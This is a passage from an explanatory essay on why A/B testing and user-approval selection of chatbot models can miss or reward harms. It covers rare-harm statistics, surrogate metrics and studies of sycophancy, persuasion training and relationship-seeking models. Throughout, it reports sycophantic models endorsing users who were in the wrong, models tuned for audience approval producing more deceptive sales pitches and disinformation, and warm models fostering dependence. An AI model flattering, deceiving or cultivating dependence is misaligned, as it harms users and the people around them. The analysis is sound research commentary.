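Even when the signs agree, a strong preference for a rare kind of conversation has little effect on a candidate's average approval. Suppose users approve of disempowering conversations 10 percentage points more often than others because they are disempowering. If candidates' rates of such conversations have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a one-standard-deviation increase in the rate raises overall approval by about 0.05 points. If overall approval has a standard deviation of 1 point across candidates, mostly for unrelated reasons, its correlation with the rate of disempowering conversations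 is about 0.05. The best-liked of 20 candidates would then be less than $0.1\,\sigma_H$ more harmful than average.

The correlation would be larger only if it came from a trait that affects most conversations. For example, a warm, validating manner might please someone who asks for a recipe, and do harm only when someone describes a delusion. Warmer, more validating candidates would then be both better liked and more harmful. This could happen even if users gave the harmful conversations only average ratings, so a study of ratings within one model could miss the correlation completely.

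The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain are more relevant here, because they changed how the model behaved in every conversation. But the researchers deliberately varied sycophancy, while a company's finalists also differ in ability, length of answers and much else. The experiments therefore can't establish how much of the variance in users' liking for the finalists is due to sycophancy. The correlation between sycophancy and liking would be about 0.32 if sycophancy accounted for 10% of that variance, and 0.1 if it accounted for 1%.

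Comparing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models, whose rates of sycophantic answers ranged from 5% to 56%, and more capable models tended to be less sycophantic. People usually prefer capable models, so the better-liked models across the whole market could easily be less sycophantic, while the better-liked among finalists of nearly equal ability could be more sycophantic. *CogManip* (2026) compares the Arena scores of 12 models with how manipulative they are, but the models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, so any pattern could mostly reflect the difference between old and new models.

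Comparing months is not much more informative, even though new models arrive over time. Sharma and colleagues calculated how each subject's popularity varied with its rate of disempowerment over about 14 months. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. Correlations this strong are common when both quantities have a steady trend, whatever the reason. Popularity is also measured as a share of all conversations, so if the share of personal subjects grows, the share of other subjects must shrink. The researchers warn that a positive correlation could appear even if users disliked disempowerment in every subject.

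### What past A/B tests could reveal

A company could estimate the right correlation from tests it has already run. It would need two numbers for every candidate that reached an A/B test, including the losers: how much users liked it, and how it scored on a test for a particular harm. Because the company chooses among candidates in the same round, it should compare each one with the average for its round. If $M_{ri}$ is the measured preference for candidate $i$ in round $r$, $H_{ri}$ is its harm score, and bars mark the round averages, the estimate is

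$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\sum_{r,i}(M_{ri}-\bar{M}_r)(H_{ri}-\bar{H}_r)}{\sqrt{\sum_{r,i}(M_{ri}-\bar{M}_r)^2\;\sum_{r,i}(H_{ri}-\bar{H}_r)^2}}.$$

Subtracting the averages keeps gradual changes in the product or its users from looking like a preference for harm. Including the candidates that weren't released matters because the released models all did well with users, so they differ too little to show much about what correlates with user preference.

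Han and colleagues have already done a similar calculation with a different score. They took ten model versions that Meta had not trained to earn hearts and used their reward model to predict each one's popularity from its answers to 10,000 fixed prompts. The predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts in A/B tests. If Meta replaced the predicted hearts with a sycophancy score, the same ten tests would give a first estimate of the correlation between sycophancy and being liked.

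With ten candidates, an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, which is too wide to settle much. A company would need about 85 candidates to have an 80% chance of telling a true correlation of 0.3 from zero, and somewhat more if they came from many small rounds. Large companies may already have that many. Meta's work on predicting engagement used 489 comparisons, though some of those may involve closely related models and so add less information.

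The harm score should come from a fixed set of prompts or from different users, so that its errors are unrelated to those in the preference score. Noise in the A/B tests makes the estimated correlation weaker than the true one, but there is no need to correct for this when predicting what the next test will select. If the next test is the same size, the company will choose by equally noisy scores, so the uncorrected correlation already accounts for this noise.

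Each harm needs its own estimate of user preference, because users might like sycophancy, dislike factual errors and be indifferent to a bias they never notice. Some harms have no good test yet, but a company that keeps the weights and system prompts of its losing candidates can run new tests on them later. It can then match the scores to the old A/B results without giving those models to users again.

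## Harms to a few users, or to people outside the test

Past A/B tests can help a company learn whether users like a common trait such as sycophancy. They are much less useful for harms that affect at most one user in a thousand, because a test large enough to show which candidate people prefer may include only a few dozen affected users. User tests also don't measure harms to people who never use the chatbot.

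### How many users a rare harm needs

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a company wants to know whether a candidate would raise that share by a quarter, to 0.0875%. The number of users it needs in each arm is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A-p_B)^2},$$

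where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true rates with the current model and the candidate. At the 5% significance level $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power $z_\beta$ is 0.84, so the squared sum is 7.85.

For a preference metric that rises from 50% to 51%, the formula gives

$$\frac{7.85 \times (0.2500+0.2499)}{0.01^2} \approx 39{,}000.$$

For the rise in signs of psychosis or mania it gives

$$\frac{7.85 \times (0.000700+0.000874)}{0.000175^2} \approx 400{,}000.$$

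The rare outcome has a much smaller variance, which helps. But the difference to detect is 57 times smaller, and the formula squares it.

With 39,000 users in each arm, the company should expect about 27 affected people on the current model and 34 on the candidate. The gap of seven is smaller than its standard error of about eight, so the test would detect the rise only about 14% of the time. A doubling, from 0.07% to 0.14%, would be much easier to detect, requiring only about 34,000 users per arm.

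Detecting a one-quarter rise in a rare outcome takes roughly $283/p_A$ users per arm, where $p_A$ is the outcome's baseline rate. For an outcome that affects one user in 100,000, that is about 28 million users per arm.

A large company can sometimes run tests of this size, though a small one cannot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimate, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. An arm of 400,000 users would be 0.05% of them, and testing 20 candidates would take about 1%. If one candidate raised the rate by a quarter, about 70 more people in its arm would show signs of psychosis or mania during the test. Releasing it to everyone would add about 140,000 people a week.

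### No cases in 10,000 users

Some harms are so rare that a test will probably contain no cases. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none among $n$ users is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 10,000 test users suffers a particular harm, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 (the rule of three). In a product with 800 million users, that could still be 240,000 people. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the company would need about three million users without a case.

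The rule also assumes that the company notices every case. If it notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000, and if it isn't looking, a count of zero sets no limit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

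Choosing among candidates makes a clean record even less reassuring. If 20 candidates all harm 3 users in 10,000, and the company tests each on 10,000 people, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show no cases. A company that prefers candidates without incidents would then pick one that is no safer than the others.

### What OpenAI's estimates measure

In the October 2025 post that gives the 0.07% estimate, OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. Platformer calculates that the three percentages equal about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

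None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the users would have had the same symptoms anyway, and some may have turned to a chatbot because they were already ill. Suicidal thoughts are common in the general population. Platformer cites a figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

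A large A/B test could help answer that question. Random assignment puts about the same share of already-ill people in each arm, so a difference too large to be chance would come from the model. But the part of the 0.07% that depends on the model may be small. Suppose the current model causes the signs in one in ten of those users, and the candidate would cause a quarter more such cases. The total would rise only from 0.07% to 0.07175%, and detecting that increase would take about 36 million users per arm.

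The company also has to find the affected users, usually with an automatic classifier that reads conversations. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post gives no error rates. Hypothetically, if the true rate is 0.07%, and the classifier catches 80% of real cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, nearly two-thirds of the users it flags will be false positives. Detecting the one-quarter rise would take about 1.3 million users per arm.

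Testing more users won't help if the classifier's errors depend on the model. If the candidate's writing style raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, the share of flagged users would go up by 0.01 percentage points, compared with 0.014 points for a real one-quarter rise. A warmer model might also lead people to talk more openly about symptoms they already had, which would make it look harmful even if it was helping.

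OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in these three areas. That is progress in the model's answers, but it doesn't show that fewer people came to harm. Platformer asked the company to publish new figures on this within six months to a year. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is also some doubt about what a good answer is. OpenAI warns that its definitions and tools will keep changing, so later figures may not be comparable with these.

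Comparing models directly on rare kinds of conversations is much easier than waiting for those conversations to occur in a user test. OpenAI used more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, and its automatic graders rated the updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. A thousand conversations are enough for this comparison because all of them are of the rare kind. However, the results can't be used to estimate how many people were harmed, because OpenAI chose the conversations to be hard.

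In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. This figure is hardly comparable with OpenAI's estimates, although Bergson and colleagues say the two converge. OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis in a single week, whereas the 0.013% is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, whether or not they used chatbots. The search would also have missed anyone whose clinician never wrote about chatbot use.

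Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This fits the idea that GPT-4o's sycophancy harmed people, but many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had more reason to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues say their study cannot establish causation.

### Why "no significant harm" is not evidence of safety

Low statistical power makes guardrails like GitHub Copilot's easy to pass, and the problem is worse for rare harms. A candidate that raises signs of psychosis or mania by a quarter would pass about 20% of the time with 400,000 users per arm, about 86% with 39,000, and almost always with 2,000.

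Identical results in both arms of a test may not rule out a large increase in harm. Suppose a company tests 40,000 users per arm and finds 28 affected people in each. The estimated difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends 0.037 percentage points either way. Since the base rate is 0.07%, the data are compatible with a rise of about half, which would be nearly 300,000 more people a week at ChatGPT's size. The company should report that interval, not just that the difference wasn't significant. It could also use a non-inferiority test, which a candidate passes only if the data rule out a rise above a stated limit.

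Correcting for multiple comparisons makes harm easier to miss. If a company tracks 20 harms and applies a Bonferroni correction, the result for each harm must be significant at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. A test with 400,000 users per arm would then detect the one-quarter rise only 41% of the time, down from 80%. Getting back to 80% would take about 770,000 users per arm.

The correction makes more sense for benefits, where a false positive means launching a useless change. For harms, a false positive usually means delaying a good model, while a missed harm reaches everyone who uses the product. A company could therefore correct its claims of benefit but not its harm metrics, though this would lead to more false alarms. With 20 independent harm metrics, a candidate no worse than the current model would still have about a 40% chance of looking significantly worse on at least one. The company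 could retest that metric on new users before rejecting the candidate.

The company could also add several harms together and test the total, which avoids most of the correction for running many tests. But a fall in one harm can then hide a rise in another. If a candidate cut signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.12% and raised signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.0875%, the total would fall from 0.22% to about 0.21%, which the company would see as an improvement.

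### Average gains that hide losses

Averages across users can hide harm in the same way. If a candidate raises the wellbeing of 99% of users by one point on a 100-point scale and lowers it by 20 points for the other 1%, average wellbeing rises by 0.79 points. A larger test would not fix this, because it would only make the company more certain that the average had gone up.

The company can look for the loss by analysing the 1% separately, if it knows who they are. In a test with 40,000 users per arm, that leaves 400 in each arm, so the standard error is ten times as large as for the whole test. A loss of 20 points would still be obvious, but a loss of two or three could easily be missed. If the company doesn't know which group to check and tries 40, it should expect about one to look significantly worse by chance. It may then dismiss a real loss as a false alarm.

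Often the company can't identify the vulnerable users. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis appeared to worsen because of chatbots, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, so an earlier diagnosis of psychosis would not have identified them. Most of the 28 had some psychiatric history, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication, but a chatbot company wouldn't normally have their medical records. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. If that pattern is typical, a company that tests mostly healthy users would learn little about the people most at risk.

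The company has to measure harm to vulnerable users directly, not just check what they prefer, because they may like the behaviour that harms them.

### People who are not in either arm

Some of the most serious alleged harms have happened to people who weren't using a chatbot. Futurism reports that a man allegedly killed his mother after coming to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that she was part of a plot to watch him. If he had been in an A/B test, OpenAI might have recorded his messages, ratings and return visits, but it would have had no data on his mother.

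Harm to other people can also distort a comparison between users. An A/B test assumes that what happens to each user depends only on the version that user gets. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. In symbols, if $z_i$ is the version assigned to user $i$, the outcome for that user is

$$Y_i(z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_n) = Y_i(z_i).$$

Comparing the two arms of a test assumes that the model given to one user doesn't affect users in the other arm. This assumption can fail when friends, couples or colleagues are in the same test. Suppose a test has 10,000 users per arm, and the candidate leads 1% of its users, or 100 people, to each treat another person in the test badly. If the victims are spread evenly, about 50 are in each arm. A survey asking users whether anyone had treated them badly would show no difference between the arms, even though the candidate caused all 100 cases.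 In practice, most of the victims would be outside the test, so the survey would not reach them.

The company could ask users how they had treated others. But a sycophantic model may have convinced them that they did nothing wrong.

### Sycophancy and the other side of an argument

The best experimental evidence of this kind of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute based on a Reddit post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported their actions or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people chose a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight turns.

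Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply was said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
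| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each change is the sycophantic group's average minus the non-sycophantic group's average. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either rating. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those in the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group. Cheng and colleagues suggest this was partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

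This is good evidence that a chatbot can change how people intend to treat someone else, but weaker evidence about what happens to that person. The imagined disputes involved no real person to apologise to. In the live study, the effect on willingness to repair was only about a third as large as in the first experiment, and the researchers measured intentions, not whether anyone later made peace. They also deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts, so more serious disputes could turn out differently.

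Refusing to apologise isn't always wrong, either. A community had judged the user to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but for the real ones the only evidence was the participant's own account, and some participants may have been right to refuse.

The experiments also had no neutral group. They compared a model that approved of the user's actions with one that disapproved, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the disapproving model making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

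A company's choice between a sycophantic candidate and a more critical one depends on the difference between them. The sycophantic model in the live study was a realistic candidate, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Across 11 released models, the average model supported the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes where the community had found the user at fault. People in the sycophantic group also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher. A company that chose by return visits would probably keep the sycophantic model, and its data would not show what the other person in each argument had lost.

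### Moloch's Bargain

Some models write for people other than their users, as when a shop uses one to write sales pitches to its customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train models to win over such an audience.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about news stories on social media. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty readers, simulated by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose between them. El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or harmful content.

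Two of the three headline results in the abstract combine figures from different models or methods. For sales, the abstract reports a 6.3% increase alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is for Llama trained only on the winning messages, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% is for Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes is Llama's, and the rises in disinformation and populist language are Qwen's. The 6.3% figure means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's 56.3% of the time, not that sales rose by 6.3%.

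The table gives matching figures for text feedback. For the last column, El and Zou repeated the experiment but described the simulated readers by age, income and similar facts instead of with short biographies.

| Model and type of content | Win rate over original model | Rate before training | Rate after training | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misleading sales pitches | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | +6% |
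| Llama, misleading sales pitches | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | +47% |
| Qwen, election disinformation | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | +8% |
| Llama, election disinformation | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% | +2% |
| Qwen, social media disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
| Llama, social media disinformation | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | −3% |

False content became more common in five of the six rows, but most of the increases come from very few messages. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, candidates or stories per task, and Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27. Reliably detecting a true rise of that size would take about 37,000 pitches from each version. Of the changes in the table, only Qwen's rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is clearly larger than sampling error. The paper's standard deviations don't measure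 this error, because they come from running the GPT-4o check three times, not from testing on new products or stories.

The strength of the effect also depends on the audience and the kind of content, as El and Zou acknowledge. With the second set of simulated readers, misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased on average across both models and both training methods, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

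Only the sales pitches were tested on real people. Shown pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred the one from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its win rate with simulated customers. The model made misleading claims in only 2.6% of its pitches, so most of its advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The increase in misleading claims may have been a side effect.

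In one example, a pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they could not check. Real buyers could return the case or leave a bad review, and El and Zou note that real audiences might punish invented details in ways that simulated ones cannot. The study measures false statements, not the money or trust that buyers lose because of them. But if a company ran an A/B test of the two versions of the model, its users would be the shops, and a shop whose sales had gone up would probably rate the model highly.

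## Harms that appear after the test ends

An A/B test can also miss harm to its users if the harm takes longer to develop than the test lasts. Meta tested versions of its social chatbot for seven days, and Ash's developers tested prompts for about 48 hours. Someone who is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot or losing interest in friends could seem satisfied for much longer than either test lasted.

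Companies can't wait six months to choose a model that they expect to replace within weeks, so they rely on a surrogate, a quick measure that stands in for a later outcome. For example, next-day return visits can stand in for whether people will still use the product in six months, or whether it benefits them.

### When a surrogate points the wrong way

Medicine has used surrogates for decades, with mixed results. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes two drugs that US regulators approved based on surrogates. Jardiance affected blood glucose in people with type 2 diabetes, and later results showed that it also reduced their risk of cardiovascular death. Aducanumab reduced visible plaque in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease but did not improve their symptoms or other outcomes. A heart drug described in *Incorporating Covariates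 into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death, but follow-up trials found that it made cardiac death more likely.

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate measure, and better values of that measure are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

The paradox can occur even if returning to a chatbot is good for everyone who does it. Suppose 80% of users are casual and 20% have a serious problem, such as debt or illness. Returning the next day raises wellbeing six months later by 1 point on a 100-point scale for casual users and by 20 points for users with a serious problem. A new candidate model is more entertaining but gives less thorough advice.

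| Users | Return rate, current model | Return rate, candidate | Benefit of returning | Change in average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual (80%) | 40% | 50% | 1 point | +0.10 |
| Serious problem (20%) | 60% | 50% | 20 points | −2.00 |
| Everyone | 44% | 50% | 4.8 points | −0.32 |

Return visits rise by 6 percentage points, and returning benefits the average user by 4.8 points. Multiplying the two predicts a gain of 0.29 points, but users lose 0.32 because the candidate drives away the people who had the most to gain. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) shows that this calculation works if the treatment acts only through the surrogate and no unmeasured trait affects both the surrogate and the outcome. The second condition fails here because having a serious problem is an unmeasured trait that affects both.

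To rule out the paradox, a company would need to know more about how the surrogate and the outcome are related. Let $\mu_0(s)$ be the average later outcome among users of the current model whose surrogate value is $s$, and $\mu_1(s)$ the same average for the candidate. Three conditions are together sufficient:

1. With the current model, users with higher surrogate values do at least as well later, so $\mu_0(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises.
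2. The candidate raises the surrogate across its whole range. For any value, at least as large a share of users exceeds it with the candidate as with the current model.
3. Among users with the same surrogate value, those who had the candidate do at least as well later, so $\mu_1(s) \ge \mu_0(s)$.

If $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the surrogate values under the two models and $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ the later outcomes, then

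$$E[Y_1] = E[\mu_1(S_1)] \ge E[\mu_0(S_1)] \ge E[\mu_0(S_0)] = E[Y_0].$$

The first inequality follows from condition 3, and the second from the other two.

In the example, 14% of the people who don't return to the current model have a serious problem, compared with 20% of those who don't return to the candidate. If people with serious problems are already worse off, the candidate's non-returning users will do worse than the current model's, which breaks condition 3. The company would not notice, because checking this condition requires the later outcome, which it doesn't have. Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers can check such conditions only in an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Applying the result to a new treatment means assuming that the relationship has stayed exactly the same, which they think is unlikely. Even when a condition is broken,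 the paradox may not have occurred.

Yin and colleagues derive a test for yes-or-no measures that needs the later outcome only for the current model. The test requires the surrogate's effect on the outcome to exceed a threshold, and small product changes will almost never pass. For example, if 60% of users don't return to the current model and a candidate lowers that to 57%, the candidate could pass only if more than 95% of the current model's non-returning users went on to do badly.

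*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes a less formal approach based on three questions. Could the treatment harm the outcome without going through the surrogate? Could something else explain the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome? Could the treatment change the surrogate in people other than those for whom it matters? A surrogate is more trustworthy if the answer to all three is "probably not".

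It would be hard to show from return visits alone that a chatbot helps its users. Flattery could damage people's judgement whether or not they come back. With an app like Ash, people may use it because they are recovering, rather than recover because they use it. A candidate model may also bring back casual users while losing those who need help.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes individual-level surrogates, which correlate with the outcome across people, from trial-level surrogates, for which a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Another weakness in the evidence that heavier users of Ash improved more is that it addresses only the individual level, while choosing prompts by return visits requires a trial-level surrogate. Ash's developers would need to show that the prompts that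 raised return visits most also improved depression scores most.

### What companies find when they keep testing

Most of the evidence on longer tests comes from social media, streaming and search. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between a short test and a long one. They think the public literature overstates how common reversals are because reversals make more interesting reading. Microsoft, for instance, had looked for experiments in which a significant result in one direction became significant in the other, and found none.

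The best-documented evidence is from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average effect over 63 days. Across 1,098 test arms, the predicted and actual effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the arms had no significant effect over 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right that often. (The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The predictions showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, 7.5 points above the actual share, so agreement can't have been higher than 92.5%.) The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it. The prediction identified 65% of the arms that were significantly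 better over 63 days.

Still, none of the arms that Netflix would have launched based on the two-week prediction was significantly worse over 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week experiments to make up for the improvements it missed, but the shorter cycle could let it run up to four times as many. Short tests therefore seem worthwhile for a company that wants more engagement.

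Sigerson and colleagues list three exceptions: changes to prices, games that push players hard to spend money, and changes to the quality or relevance of content. Changing content quality is the most similar to choosing a chatbot. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The terms that mattered most had been limiting clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

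A change can also reduce use at first and increase it later. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Facebook tried sending only relevant notifications, and people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

Bing deliberately made its search results worse in one experiment. People typed more queries to finish the same task, but over time they came back less often. Similarly, a chatbot that takes three messages to give an answer could score well in a test that counts users' messages, at least for a week or two.

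If sycophancy is like clickbait, users will eventually tire of it and a long enough test will show this. But Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, and their examples come from other products. Their evidence is also selective, because companies usually stop a test early if the results are very bad or very good, and save long tests for their most important changes. The experts themselves say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

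### Effects that fade and effects that grow

The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. In a novelty effect, people react strongly to a change because it is new, then get used to it. Pinterest found that adding badges raised daily active users by 7% soon after the test began, but by only 2.5% later. One platform at the workshop ignores the first few days of data for this reason. The experts disagreed about how often novelty leads to a wrong decision.

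Effects on retention tend to grow over time instead. On social media, a change to the ranking can take about a month to reach half its final effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it reaches only about 15% of that size after seven days. Detecting it on day seven would take about 45 times as many users as detecting it at full size.

A company could try to predict a change's long-term effect from past tests, but this works only if the new change works in the same way as the old ones. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a team that finds that engagement on day seven predicts engagement on day 60, and then starts sending notifications every seven days. The notifications raise day-seven engagement, but it no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before. A chatbot that ended each conversation by promising to check in tomorrow could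 make next-day return a less reliable predictor in the same way.

Such predictions also usually assume that two users who behaved alike during the test will behave alike later, whichever version they had. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against this assumption in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. One reason it can fail is that users often keep the new version after the measurement period ends, so it goes on affecting them. This normally happens with chatbots, since the company launches the winning version.

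### Do return visits show that a chatbot helps?

All these comparisons are between early use and later use, so a company that could perfectly predict how many people will be using its chatbot in six months still might not know whether those people are better off.

OpenAI argues that people come back to something useful, and that those whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term. For many tasks this is convincing. A programmer finds out quickly whether the code runs and won't keep spending time on a tool that fails. Return visits are probably also a better measure than time spent, since a good answer can make a visit shorter.

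But the two measures may be hard to separate. People came back sooner after longer sessions on a content platform studied in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). The median difference was about 2.2 hours between sessions above and below five minutes. This doesn't show that long sessions cause return visits, but a company that selects for one could easily get more of the other.

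A more serious objection to using return visits as a measure of success is that people also return to things they depend on, including cigarettes and slot machines. A chatbot that solves someone's problem may lose a user, because a person who gets over a breakup or recovers from depression has less reason to open the app. A chatbot can therefore score higher by making users dependent than by helping them recover.

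Some evidence suggests that heavy chatbot use can go along with lower wellbeing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, and the researchers' analysis suggests this was mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. But people who are lonely or becoming unhappy may turn to chatbots more, and nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not answer the second survey.

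### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Experiments can separate the effect of a chatbot from differences between the people who use it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials with 3,534 people in the UK. The researchers made five versions of a Llama model by adjusting its internal activations. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to form a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 people talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

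In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and risen by about the same amount for the relationship-avoiding ones. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

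Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress, a sign of attachment, by asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Distress averaged about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions of the AI. It rose over the month in every group, and faster with these versions, though most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. After four weeks, but not after a single conversation, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also more interested in future AI companionship.

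This attachment came with no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm from warmth. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics.

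Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", which also occurs in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. That figure means little alone, because about a quarter of participants would fit this pattern even if both measures rose or fell at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

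The trial can't show which version people would have returned to by choice, because the researchers set the schedule. The one test of behaviour was whether people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. Overall, 44% did, with no significant difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups. The evidence for dependence therefore comes mostly from what people said about their feelings.

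A company comparing a warm model with a cold one would have chosen the warm one on the first day and again after four weeks, though by a smaller margin. If both trends had continued, the warm model's lead would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but nobody has tested that. A moderately relationship-seeking version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less relationship-seeking than that version, so choosing by early ratings could still push models towards the one people become most attached to.

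### Three weeks of flattery

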